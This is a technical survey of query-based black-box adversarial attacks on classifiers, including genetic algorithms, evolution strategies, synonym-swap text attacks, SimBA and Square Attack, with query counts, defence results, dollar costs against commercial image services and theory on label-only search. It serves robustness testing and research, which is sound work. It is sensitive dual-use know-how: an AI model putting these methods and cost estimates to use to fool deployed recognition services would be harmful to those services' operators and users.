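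Parent selection has a fault like the one in GenAttack's crossover as printed. A candidate's chance of selection is its fitness divided by the population's total fitness. Every fitness is negative before the first success, so this rule favors worse candidates. With two candidates at −0.9 and −0.1, the worse one would be chosen 90% of the time.

POBA-GA fooled VGG19 on 96% of 250 ImageNet pictures, although another table in the paper gives 98%. It needed 536 queries on average for its first success and 3,786 for a full run, which includes reducing the noise. In the same comparison, AutoZOOM succeeded on every picture but needed 1,686 queries for its first success. POBA-GA's final noise was about a quarter the size of AutoZOOM's by a per-pixel Euclidean measure.

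Only the modest starting noise and the later penalty restrained the perturbation, so the 96% isn't comparable with rates under a fixed limit such as 0.05. The paper is also inconsistent about the starting population. Its background section mentions examples made by white-box attacks, but the method and the experimental settings describe only random noise. If the population did include white-box examples, 536 would not be the number of queries a black-box attack needs.

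Chen and colleagues also tried POBA-GA on Google's image service, with 20 candidates over 50 generations, or 1,000 queries. They show the result for only one picture, so a success rate can't be estimated. A starting candidate had already fooled the service, and most of the queries went into raising the service's confidence in the wrong label, eggs, from 64% to 83% by the last generation.

### Swapping words for synonyms

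A reader can see every changed word, so a text attack has to preserve meaning rather than rely on changes too small to notice. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) use whole texts as candidates, and each mutation replaces one word with a near-synonym.

The mutation works as follows:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions.
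2. Find up to eight near neighbours in a word embedding, a table that gives each word a position in space. The attack uses an embedding adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms and not merely related words.
3. Keep the four that a language model rates as most natural in the sentence.
4. Try each of the four on the target model and use the one that gives the target class the highest score.

Fitness is the classifier's score for the target class. The algorithm keeps the fittest text unchanged and picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness. Crossover takes each word from either parent with equal chance, which works because every candidate has the same number of words.

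In one example, a film review calls the acting, the plot and the choice of actors "terrible". The attack replaces the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying". It also replaces "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier's label changes from negative, with 78.0% confidence, to positive, with 59.8%.

With a population of 60 and at most 20 generations, the attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version, which applied the same mutation repeatedly to one text, succeeded on 52%. The gap suggests that the population helps, but the paper doesn't report how many queries either version used.

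Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs. It could alter only the second sentence, which averages nine words, and could change at most 25% of those words, or about two.

Twenty volunteers judged the sentiment of 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. A text attack needs a check like this because the percentage of changed words doesn't show whether the meaning stayed the same.

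The mutations also use queries. At these settings, the starting population takes up to 240 queries, and each generation takes 60 to measure fitness and up to 236 for mutations. A run that fails could therefore use about 6,200 queries, of which 1,200 measure fitness.

### Learning which changes belong together

GenAttack's mutations treat every number in the noise pattern alike. A covariance-adapting evolution strategy, usually called CMA-ES, learns which numbers should vary a lot and which should vary together. It keeps a centre m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, and draws each generation's candidates from

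x = m + σz, where z ~ N(0, C).

The search ranks the candidates by fitness, moves the centre towards the best of them, and adjusts C so that similar steps become more likely. If brightening two neighbouring pixels together keeps lowering the correct class's score, later candidates will tend to brighten both.

For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the covariance matrix C would have about 11 billion distinct entries. One solution is to search on a coarser grid, as GenAttack does for large pictures. Another is to keep only the diagonal of C, which records how much each number should vary but not how the numbers vary together.

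Roith and colleagues quote results for both versions from a 2019 study by Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, which used coarse noise against InceptionV3. In untargeted attacks, the full version succeeded on 99.2% of pictures with an average of 630 queries, and the diagonal version on 97.2% with 533. In targeted attacks, which are harder, the full version succeeded on 100% and the diagonal version on 94%, both with about 6,700 queries. Learning which numbers to change together seems to matter more in targeted attacks.

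Consensus-based optimisation is an older, general-purpose search method that Roith and colleagues apply to adversarial attacks. In their tests it usually keeps 50 candidates. It gives them softmax weights, like those GenAttack uses to choose parents, but uses the weights to calculate an average pattern c, the consensus point. Each candidate then moves according to

x ← x − a(x − c) + b(x − c)ξ.

The middle term pulls the candidate towards the consensus, with strength set by the constant a. The last term adds noise in proportion to the candidate's distance from the consensus, where the constant b sets the noise strength and ξ is a fresh random number for each entry in the pattern. Candidates far from the consensus therefore explore widely, and the noise fades as they come together.

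In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with no pixel value moving by more than 0.05, this method took 494 queries on average. Diagonal CMA took 840, and the gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues took 1,823. All three succeeded on every picture. On ImageNet, consensus-based optimisation succeeded in 98.5% of untargeted attacks against InceptionV3, with 417 queries on average. In targeted attacks it succeeded on 96.5% of pictures but needed 14,478 queries, more than twice as many as CMA. Roith and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this weakness.

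They also show that evolution and gradient estimation can be nearly the same. If every candidate jumps to the consensus point and then receives noise of a fixed size, the method becomes "consensus hopping". They prove that both consensus hopping and the gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues approximate a step along the gradient when the objective is smooth, the noise is small and there are infinitely many samples. On CIFAR-10, consensus hopping took 1,833 queries, almost the same as the gradient-estimating attack.

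How a search enforces the perturbation limit also affects how many queries it needs. GenAttack's released code clips the picture but not the stored noise, which can waste queries on changes that have no effect. Roith and colleagues avoided this for diagonal CMA by writing the noise as ε·tanh(s), which stays within the limit for any s. The average number of queries fell from 984 to 840, and the failure rate fell from 0.5% to zero.

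The mutation has to suit the encoding too. Consensus-based optimisation failed on 20.9% of ImageNet pictures against InceptionV3 when each candidate described 50 coloured squares to add to the picture. The failure rate fell to 1.2% when each candidate was a full noise pattern and mutation added random squares to it. Square Attack, a simpler method that keeps one pattern and accepts a random square only if it helps, failed on 0.3%, so a good mutation mattered more here than having a population.

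### Searching among generated pictures

A search can also work without an original picture. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses a generative network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a requested class. Each candidate is one such list, with 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects. The genetic algorithm searches for a list that makes the generator produce, for example, a 3 that the classifier labels as a 9.

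These pictures are not altered versions of existing images, so no perturbation limit applies and they fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example. They count as attacks only if a person still sees the requested class. Nesmachnow and Toutouh say this is true of all of them, but they don't describe a study with human judges like the one for film reviews.

They tried two fitness functions:

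f₁ = 1 − p_top

f₂ = 1 − (p_top − p_second) + 1 − p_requested

The first function, f₁, rewards low confidence in whichever class scores highest. The second rewards a near-tie between the top two classes and a low score for the requested class. The second produced more attacks, which made up 35% of the generated digits and 75% of the objects, compared with 24% and 58% for f₁.

These percentages are shares of all the pictures generated during the search, not attack success rates. Children resemble their parents, so one weakness in the classifier can produce thousands of similar attacks. The paper doesn't say how many queries it took to find the first attack. A local search with restarts is a fairer comparison because it had the same number of evaluations. The genetic algorithm found about 28% more attacks than the local search on digits and 36% more on objects.

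### What each fitness needs from the model

All the fitness functions below need at least one confidence score. The encodings and mutations don't need scores, except in the text attack, where mutation also uses them to choose a synonym.

| Method | What a candidate encodes | What the fitness rewards | Model output that the fitness reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pixel Attack, CIFAR-10 | One pixel's position and colour | A high target score | Target class's score |
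| One Pixel Attack, ImageNet | One pixel's position and colour | A low score for the correct class | Correct class's score |
| EvoBA | A picture with a few recoloured pixels | A low score for the correct class | Top label and its score |
| POBA-GA | Noise over the whole picture | A wrong class's lead over the correct one, then less noise | Scores of the correct class and the strongest wrong class |
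| 2018 text attack | A text with some words replaced | A high target score | Target class's score |
| Consensus-based optimisation, untargeted | Noise, often on a coarse grid | A wrong class's lead over the correct one | Scores of the correct class and the strongest wrong class |
| Consensus-based optimisation and diagonal CMA, targeted on CIFAR-10 | Noise for every colour value | A high target probability, on a log scale | Target class's probability, calculated from all the outputs |
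| Generated pictures, f₁ | Input numbers for a generator | Low confidence in the top class | Top score |
| Generated pictures, f₂ | Input numbers for a generator | A near-tie at the top and a low score for the requested class | Top two scores and the requested class's score |

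## Counting the queries and what they cost

Every confidence score that a fitness function reads costs a query. For a genetic algorithm, the total is easy to work out:

queries = population size × number of generations.

GenAttack has six candidates, so its median of 11,081 queries on ImageNet comes to about 1,850 generations.

The elite passes into the next generation unchanged, so an implementation can store its score instead of querying the model again. Each generation after the first then takes five queries, and 11,081 queries are enough for about 2,200 generations. Storing the score is safe only if the model always returns the same scores for the same picture. If the scores vary at random, a candidate with one lucky score would keep it and could remain the elite for many generations.

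Some papers count generations or iterations instead of queries, which can make an attack seem to need far fewer queries than it does. Zarzecki and Arabas describe one column as the number of queries until the first success, but its values run from 1 to about 50 with a population of 500, so they are almost certainly generations. The genetic algorithm's average of 4.2 in its best setting would then be about 2,100 queries.

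*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares its own method, which tests ten candidates per iteration, with Square Attack, which tests one. On MNIST, the paper's method averages 1,247 iterations, or about 12,470 queries, while Square Attack averages 887 of each. But the paper's method ends with noise about half the size, measured by Euclidean distance.

### GenAttack's results

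Alzantot and colleagues count one query for each picture the model evaluates. All their attacks were targeted, with a random target class for each picture.

| Target model | Pictures | Largest pixel change | Query cap | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.30 | 100,000 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 100 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 11,081 |
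| The same, basic attack | 100 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 97,493 |

The smaller noise grid and the shrinking mutations, which the basic attack lacks, together cut the median query count by a factor of nearly nine.

On CIFAR-10, the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every picture with a comparable amount of distortion, so adversarial examples seem to have existed even for the 3.5% of pictures on which GenAttack failed. Those failures probably came from a limit of GenAttack's search or its query budget.

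### Comparison with attacks that estimate the gradient

ZOO estimates the gradient one colour value at a time, using two queries per value. A complete gradient for Inception-v3 would take 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by updating randomly chosen values instead of waiting for a full gradient. Even so, when Alzantot and colleagues ran the original ZOO code, it took a median of 2,118,222 queries on MNIST, 2,064,798 on CIFAR-10 and 2,611,456 on ImageNet.

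The GenAttack paper reports that its attack needs 2,126 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST, 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 237 times fewer on ImageNet. Part of this gap probably comes from the stopping rule, because GenAttack stops at its first success, while ZOO also tries to make the noise smaller. Ilyas and colleagues note that ZOO runs on a fixed budget. That would explain why its median query counts for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ by less than 3%, even though a CIFAR-10 picture has about four times as many values as an MNIST digit.

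GenAttack still has an advantage. Its median of 996 queries on MNIST is fewer than the 1,568 that ZOO's method would need to estimate one full gradient for a digit image.

AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients along random directions instead of one value at a time, comes much closer to GenAttack's query count. Its median on ImageNet was 13,099 queries, and GenAttack used 15% fewer. AutoZOOM also changed the images more. Its largest pixel change was 0.75, fifteen times GenAttack's limit, and its Euclidean distance per pixel was about 3.5 times GenAttack's.

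The closest rival is the gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which uses *natural evolution strategies*. It works as follows:

1. Draw 25 random noise patterns u₁ to u₂₅, each covering the whole picture.
2. For each pattern, query the model on x + σu and on x − σu, where x is the current picture and σ is 0.001.
3. Subtract the second target score from the first, and multiply the pattern by the difference.
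4. Add up the 25 weighted patterns to get the estimate g.

As a formula, with F for the target score and n = 50 queries,

g = (1 / nσ) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Suppose the target score is 0.0031 when one pattern is added and 0.0029 when it is subtracted. The estimate then gives that pattern a positive weight. Another pattern that lowers the score by half as much gets half the weight and the opposite sign. The weighted sum of the patterns roughly indicates the direction that raises the score. The attack moves each pixel value up or down by a fixed step in that direction, then clips the result to the limit.

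An estimate from 25 directions in a 268,203-dimensional space is crude, but it takes 50 queries instead of the 536,406 needed to cover every dimension. The method discards the noisy copies after each estimate, whereas a genetic algorithm keeps its candidates and breeds new ones from them.

Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 14,737 queries for this attack, so GenAttack needs about 25% fewer at the same pixel limit. Ilyas and colleagues report 11,550 for their own attack, over 1,000 pictures. GenAttack needs only 4% fewer queries than that, and its median comes from 100 pictures. On this evidence, the two attacks need about the same number of queries.

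### What raises or lowers the count

An ImageNet picture for Inception-v3 has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the basic GenAttack needed about 121 times as many queries. The larger input is only part of the cause, because the ImageNet model also has 1,000 classes instead of ten, and a random target class among 1,000 may be much further from the original image.

In untargeted attacks, larger pictures can be easier to attack. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel and a light penalty on the noise, the genetic algorithm that Zarzecki and Arabas tested fooled their ImageNet model on 90% of pictures and their CIFAR-10 model on 61%. They attribute this to the number of dimensions and classes. A fixed limit per pixel allows a larger total change when there are more pixels, and with more classes, some wrong class is likely to be close.

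Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six candidates because each extra candidate adds a query to every generation. With twelve, GenAttack would have to finish in fewer than about 920 generations to use fewer queries in total. A tester who can run the model on many pictures at once might choose a larger population, since running time then depends mainly on the number of generations.

With the SimBA attack, a targeted attack takes seven or eight times as many queries as an untargeted one. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reports medians of 944 queries for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and 7,038 for targeted ones with random targets. When the attack uses wave-like patterns instead of single pixels, the medians are 582 and 4,854. The choice of target also matters. Getting a picture of a pig classified as a wild boar should take far fewer queries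 than getting it classified as an airliner.

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zarzecki and Arabas, doubling the perturbation limit from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 61% to 97% and cut the average time to first success from 11.2 to 4.2 generations. At a limit of 0.01, the algorithm succeeded on only 2.6% of pictures, all in the first generation, so the search contributed nothing beyond random noise.

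**The defence.** Alzantot and colleagues report the following medians for GenAttack:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 804 | 11,081 |
| Fewer colour levels | 2,796 | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression, limit raised to 0.15 | 3,541 | 23,822 |
| Training on adversarial examples made with other models | not tested | 21,966 |
| Random pixel removal and reconstruction, limit raised to 0.15 | 5,888 × 32 | not tested |

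The JPEG figures understate the defence's effect because the attacker was allowed three times the usual pixel change. Even so, the attack needed about four times as many queries on CIFAR-10 and twice as many on ImageNet.

The last row has by far the highest query count. Each of the 5,888 candidates needed 32 queries to average out the randomness in its score, so a typical success took 188,416 queries, over 230 times as many as without the defense. This exceeds the 100,000-query cap for the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, so the researchers must have either applied the cap to candidates in this test or lifted it.

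Most of that rise comes from the averaging. The number of candidates grew only about sevenfold, although the attacker also had the larger limit. Fewer repeats would reduce the queries needed for each candidate, but more candidates would become the elite by luck.

### Reading a published count

Median query counts usually cover successful attacks only. ZOO's ImageNet median of 2.6 million queries comes from the 18% of pictures on which it succeeded. It has no median over all 100 pictures, since most attacks never finished. The ratio of 237 between ZOO and GenAttack therefore compares ZOO's 18 successes with GenAttack's full set. An attack that succeeds only on easy pictures can have a very low median.

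The query cap matters for the same reason. Guo and colleagues stopped their targeted attacks after 30,000 iterations, or at most 60,000 queries. The basic GenAttack needed a median of 97,493 queries on ImageNet, so under that cap its success rate would have dropped from 100% to below 50%. The median over its remaining successes would also have dropped, to 60,000 or less.

A paper's query count also depends on whether it reports the median or the average. SimBA's untargeted median is 944 queries but its average is 1,665, because a few difficult pictures need many times more queries than the rest. Guo and colleagues consider the median more representative, which is reasonable for describing a typical picture. The average is better for estimating a bill, since the cost of attacking 1,000 pictures is 1,000 times the average cost per picture.

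Some attacks continue after their first success to make the change to the input smaller. POBA-GA averaged 536 queries to its first success but 3,786 for a full run. Alzantot and colleagues counted AutoZOOM's queries only up to its first success, to avoid penalising it for this extra work. This made the query comparison fair, but AutoZOOM's results had more noise than they would have had after a full run.

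Targeted and untargeted query counts are also often listed together. EvoBA's average of 1,242 queries on ImageNet is about one-ninth of GenAttack's 11,081, but the two aren't directly comparable because EvoBA counts any wrong class as a success and limits the number of altered pixels instead of the size of each change.

Many untargeted attacks are also easy. In Suya and colleagues' tests on Inception-v3, about 35% of Square Attack's untargeted attempts succeeded on the first query, before the attack had received any feedback. If 35 of 100 pictures take one query each and the other 65 take 3,000 each, the average is about 1,950. To avoid being misled by such an average, a tester can report how often random noise of the same size succeeds.

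Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on harder tasks, including targeted attacks, small perturbation limits and models trained to resist adversarial examples. On easy tasks, nearly every attack succeeds, so the differences between attacks disappear.

Rerunning a competing attack doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. When Guo and colleagues ran the natural-evolution-strategies attack with its default settings, targeted attacks succeeded 98.7% of the time with an average of 20,614 queries. Untargeted attacks succeeded only 85.4% of the time and averaged 28,174 queries. The untargeted results understate what the method can do, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Better settings would probably have closed the gap, so SimBA's lead in the untargeted test is partly due to poor tuning of the other attack.

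The query count also leaves out any help an attack gets from other models. In one comparison, ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute models, averaged 1,242 queries, while Square Attack, which uses none, averaged 2,317. Suya and colleagues re-examined this comparison by giving Square Attack the same substitutes. They first made adversarial examples for the substitutes and tried them on the target, then ran Square Attack only where those examples failed. This combined attack averaged 117 queries, less than a tenth of the ODS-RGF average.

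### Genetic search against simpler searches

SimBA changes a single image one step at a time and keeps no population. If adding a step in one direction doesn't lower the correct class's score, it tries subtracting the step. The directions are perpendicular to one another and none is used twice, so after T accepted steps of length s, the noise has Euclidean length s√T. With the step length of 0.2 used in Guo and colleagues' experiments, 400 accepted steps give noise of length 4.

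This works because a helpful direction is easy to find. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding or subtracting a random low-frequency wave pattern lowered the correct class's score 98% of the time, and changing a single colour value did so 73% of the time. An update takes only 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, whereas GenAttack uses five or six queries on a generation that may not improve the elite.

SimBA's targeted medians of 7,038 and 4,854 queries are both lower than GenAttack's 11,081, but they don't show which attack is better because the test conditions differed. Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on ResNet-50, while GenAttack's result is for Inception-v3, which Guo and colleagues found noticeably harder to attack. SimBA also doesn't have GenAttack's limit of 0.05 per pixel. In its single-pixel version, each accepted step changes one colour value by 0.2.

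Square Attack is a closer match because it limits how much each pixel can change. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes the attack as setting the noise inside each random square to plus or minus the full limit. It reports that Square Attack uses 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than earlier methods on ImageNet, but cautions that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks.

*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* gives more recent figures for Square Attack, which succeeded on all 100 pictures from each data set, using an average of 887 queries on MNIST, 471 on CIFAR-10 and 2,209 on ImageNet.

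Square Attack's objective contributes to this performance. It is normally the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so the search moves toward that wrong class. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports that the search drifts when the objective is cross-entropy, which depends only on the correct class's score. A genetic algorithm whose fitness function leaves out the other classes' scores could have the same problem. Testing both kinds of fitness function on the same images would show how many extra queries this drift causes.

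Suya and colleagues regard efficient random searches such as Square Attack as the state of the art when all scores are available and the perturbation has a fixed limit. They also say, when discussing targeted attacks on ImageNet, that attacks with full scores succeed almost every time within 10,000 queries. GenAttack's median is above 10,000, so it would succeed on fewer than half of its pictures within that many queries. This is the best indication that genetic search has fallen behind on targeted attacks too, although the attacks weren't compared directly on the same pictures.

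Newer work doesn't provide a fairer comparison. The 2026 comparison by Zarzecki and Arabas includes a genetic algorithm and six other optimisers but neither SimBA nor Square Attack. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts SimBA and Square Attack to search the internal representation of an image generator. A tester who wants one could start from *BlackboxBench* (2023), which implements 29 query-based attacks in one framework, and run them with the same model, limit and cap.

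When a classifier's scores are available, a GenAttack failure is weak evidence that the classifier is robust, because a simpler attack that probably needs fewer queries may succeed on the same picture. A robustness test should include at least one such attack.

### Money and time

In 2019, Guo and colleagues gave the price of Google's image service as $1.50 per thousand pictures. The table also uses a 2018 price of $2.40 for another service, quoted by Ilyas and colleagues, and assumes one answer per second.

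| Queries | At $1.50 per thousand | At $2.40 per thousand | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.50 | $2.40 | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | $15 | $24 | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 | $150 | $240 | 28 hours |

These prices are old and the speed is only an example, so a tester should substitute the service's current price and rate limit. The time is the number of queries divided by the rate limit.

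At the lower price, the median ImageNet attack costs about $17 per picture with GenAttack, $146 with the basic version, and about $3,900 with ZOO, which would also take 30 days. On CIFAR-10, the randomised defence raises GenAttack's cost from $1.21 to $283 per picture. That may deter an attacker who has many pictures to alter, but not one who needs a single success.

The total cost of a test depends on the average number of queries per attack, including failed attacks. For 1,000 untargeted SimBA attacks, the average of 1,665 queries gives a cost of about $2,500, while using the median of 944 would give $1,416. If the average excludes the 1.4% of attacks that failed, they could add as much as $420, because each could use up to 20,000 queries before stopping.

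When a service accepts several queries at once, a genetic algorithm can use several times as many queries as an attack that sends them one at a time and still finish sooner, unless the rate limit applies to individual queries. GenAttack can send all six candidates of a generation together, so 1,850 generations at one second each take about 31 minutes instead of three hours. SimBA and Square Attack have to wait for each answer before choosing the next change, so at one second per answer, Square Attack's ImageNet average of 2,209 queries would take 37 minutes.

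On services that return scores for only a few labels, an attacker can't compute a targeted fitness while the target class is missing from the list. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem on Google's service by lowering the highest score among the picture's original top three labels. Their attack succeeded if all three disappeared from the top of the list.

The attack succeeded on about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 queries each, which cost at most $7.50 per picture at the 2019 price. In one example, the top labels for a picture of camera equipment became "weapon" and "gun", both at 94%. The service had already given these labels 53% and 61% for the unaltered picture, so the attack raised the scores of existing labels instead of adding new ones.

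In *When George Clooney is not George Clooney*, Kim and Woo (2018) tested a genetic algorithm on commercial celebrity-recognition services. Their algorithm is also called GenAttack, but it is separate from the one by Alzantot and colleagues. It repeatedly adds noise to a photograph, and it deceived Amazon's service with a probability of 86.6% and Naver's with a probability of 100%. The abstract gives no query count for these successes, and no noise limit that would indicate how visible the changes were.

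## What happens to the search when only the label is returned

GenAttack can still compute its fitness formula when a model returns only a label. If the label is "hog", the attacker can write it as a list of 1,000 scores, with 1 for "hog" and 0 for every other class, and run the algorithm as before. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) writes labels this way. Its loss is the highest entry among the other classes minus the target's entry, so it can take only two values, 1 until the attack succeeds and −1 once it has.

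### Six candidates with the same fitness

Suppose the target is "airliner" and the model answers "hog" for all six candidates. GenAttack's fitness formula, as printed, gives each candidate log 0 − log 1, which is minus infinity. The softmax then divides zero by zero, and the program either stops or fills its variables with "not a number".

With the 10⁻³⁰ that the released code adds, every unsuccessful candidate instead has a fitness of −69.08, whatever its label. For example, a candidate that the model labels "wild boar" gets this value because it has 0 for "airliner" and a total of 1 for the other classes. A successful candidate gets +69.08, but the search ends once one is found.

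The table compares the algorithm's steps for the six candidates from the earlier example, at a temperature of 0.3.

| Step | With scores | With the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the elite | Candidate 5, which has the highest target score | Any of the six |
| Choose parents | Candidate 5 fills half the places on average | Each candidate has a 1/6 chance of filling each place |
| Cross candidates 5 and 3 | 73% of the child comes from candidate 5 | 50% comes from each parent |
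| Mutate | Later selection favours the changes that helped | Nothing separates helpful changes from harmful ones |
| Clip to the limit | Works | Works |
| Test for success | Works | Works |

The algorithm still runs and produces new pictures, but selection no longer favours better candidates. What remains is random change inside the perturbation limit.

The rule for breaking ties now affects where the search goes. The published algorithm puts the elite first in the next generation, and many programming libraries resolve a tie by taking the first entry. Together, these make the first pattern in the random starting population the elite for the whole run. Each number in a child has a one-in-six chance of coming directly from this pattern, and tracing a number back to it takes six generations on average. The population therefore stays close to an arbitrary starting point. If the code breaks ties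 at random, the population drifts around the allowed region instead.

Other score-based searches fail in different ways. The 2018 text attack picks parents in proportion to the target's score, so it divides zero by a total of zero. EvoBA gives all its copies a fitness of 0 but must still keep one, so it goes on recolouring random pixels. Consensus-based optimisation gives all candidates equal weight, which pulls them towards their average whether or not that point is any better.

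Attacks that estimate gradients may leave the image unchanged. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) explains that a label is insensitive to small changes in the input, so comparing the labels of two nearby inputs reveals nothing. In the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, both noisy copies of the image nearly always get the same label, so the estimated gradient is zero. SimBA accepts a step only if the correct class's score falls, so it rejects every step that leaves the label unchanged.

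### The mutation schedule reads the tie as a stall

On large images, GenAttack shrinks its mutations when the search stalls, to protect a good pattern. When only the label is returned, the fitness never improves, so the algorithm records a stall every 100 generations even though there is no good pattern to protect.

The mutation rate falls from 0.5 to its minimum of 0.1 after 16 stalls. By then the search has run for 1,600 generations, and its roughly 9,600 queries have returned no useful information. If the classifier returned scores, a typical attack on an ImageNet picture would be nearly finished after that many queries.

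The released code takes longer to reach the minimum. When only the label is returned, the margin it uses to measure progress is always 0 − 1 = −1, so it waits 300 generations before counting each stall. Sixteen stalls take 4,800 generations, or 28,800 queries.

Smaller mutations also make each new picture more like the ones that have already failed, so the search explores less with each query. The settings that Alzantot and colleagues used for MNIST and CIFAR-10 avoid this second problem because they keep the mutation rate at 0.05 and let a single mutation be as large as the perturbation limit. However, candidates still tie in fitness under these settings.

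### The odds of hitting the target by chance

Random noise can still succeed by luck. The odds depend on the share of allowed noise patterns that the model would assign to the target class. This share varies with the picture, the target and the limit, so any single figure is an assumption. If it is one in a million and the queries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100,000 queries is

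1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If one pattern in a million works, a million random queries, GenAttack's cap for ImageNet, have a 63% chance of finding one. The chance falls to 0.1% if only one pattern in a billion works.

GenAttack's queries aren't independent, because its candidates are closely related. If one reaches the target class, those related to it probably would too. Successes therefore cluster, and the chance of finding any is lower than it would be for independent guesses with the same share of successful patterns.

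One in a million is also probably too high for a targeted attack on a large picture. Suppose each of the 268,203 colour values has a right and a wrong direction, and all of them matter equally. If the directions are chosen at random, like coin tosses, the numbers of right and wrong choices typically differ by about 500, and right choices outnumber wrong ones by more than roughly 2,460 only once in a million tries. Even then, the noise achieves less than 1% of what it would with every direction right. Random noise would therefore reach the target once in a million tries only if noise with every direction right could reach it using less than 1% of the limit. On GenAttack's smaller grid of 27,648 numbers, the figure is about 3%. Real classifiers aren't this simple, but the calculation shows why random noise is so much weaker than noise that follows feedback.

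The same assumption gives the amount of information in a label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one of them is easy to predict. If the answer to "is this the target class?" is yes with probability p, it carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For p = 0.000001 this is about 0.00002 bits, so 100,000 answers together carry at most about two bits. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes the general point that a query that returns the model's whole output gives the attacker far more information than one that returns a label.

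But a label can carry nearly a full bit of information right beside the decision boundary, where a small change is about as likely to alter the label as not. Attacks designed for labels can therefore do much better than this calculation suggests. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* studies budgets below 1,000 queries.

### Needles in haystacks

In the theory of evolutionary algorithms, a *plateau* is a region in which all candidates have the same fitness. In the "needle in a haystack" problem, one point has fitness 1 and all the others have fitness 0, so the others form a single plateau. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2003) proves how many queries this problem takes.

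The theorem applies to a finite search space S in which any point could be the needle. The search method learns about the needle only from the fitness of the points it tries, and its cost is the number of queries up to and including the first one that hits the needle. In the worst case over the needle's position, the expected cost of the best possible method is

(|S| + 1) / 2.

The bound holds for every randomised search, including genetic algorithms with any population size, crossover rule or mutation rule. It holds even with unlimited computing time between queries.

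To prove this, suppose the needle is hidden uniformly at random in S. After m misses, the remaining |S| − m points are equally likely to be the needle, whatever the method has done so far. So no order of trying them is better than another, and on average the needle turns up halfway through. Random guessing that may repeat points takes |S| queries on average, only about twice the minimum.

A real attack normally has many successful pictures to find. For this case, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give an average of

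(|X| + 1) / (n + 1)

queries, where X is the search space and n is the number of successful points in it. This holds for methods that never repeat a query, averaged over every possible placement of the successful points. If one point in a million succeeds and the space is very large, the average is about a million queries, the same as for random guessing.

Real classifiers don't fit the last condition. Nearby pictures mostly get the same label, so successful pictures cluster in regions. Igel and Toussaint show that search methods need not perform equally well when the set of possible problems excludes some arrangements, such as those with more than a certain number of local optima. A label-only attack can exploit these regions without contradicting the theorem. GenAttack can't do this with its usual fitness function, because that function stays constant until the search reaches the target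 region.

Yes-or-no answers don't by themselves make a search slow either. Droste and colleagues also proved that if each query has at most k possible answers and any point in the search space S could be the unique best one, the expected number of queries is at least about log_k |S| − 1. With two answers and 1,048,576 points, that minimum is only 19, because each question can eliminate half of the remaining points. For the needle problem in the same space, the minimum is about 524,000, because each "no" eliminates only one point.

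### Why a little feedback changes so much

Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, calculate how long the simplest evolutionary algorithm takes to find a needle. It keeps one string of bits, flips each bit with probability p to make a child, and replaces the parent unless the child is worse. On a plateau no child is worse, so the string wanders. For a string of ℓ bits with a random start, the expected number of steps to the needle is

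Σ C(ℓ, j) / (1 − (1 − 2p)ʲ), summed over j from 1 to ℓ,

where C(ℓ, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of ℓ.

A string of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible values, so the needle is again about one in a million. With the classic mutation rate of 1/20, the formula gives about 1.67 million steps, while random guessing takes about 1.05 million. Evolution is slower because children resemble their parents, so the search often returns to strings it has already tried. Raising the mutation rate p towards 1/2 shortens the search, and at 1/2 the child inherits nothing and the algorithm becomes random guessing. GenAttack's schedule instead lowers the mutation rate. The formula is for bit strings, so the exact numbers don't carry over to noise patterns.

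Doerr and Kelley also analyse a version in which the fitness rises each time the next block of bits, from left to right, is correct. Their formula gives the following for the same 20 bits and mutation rate.

| When the fitness rises | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| Only when all 20 bits are correct | 1.67 million |
| After each block of five correct bits | About 960 |
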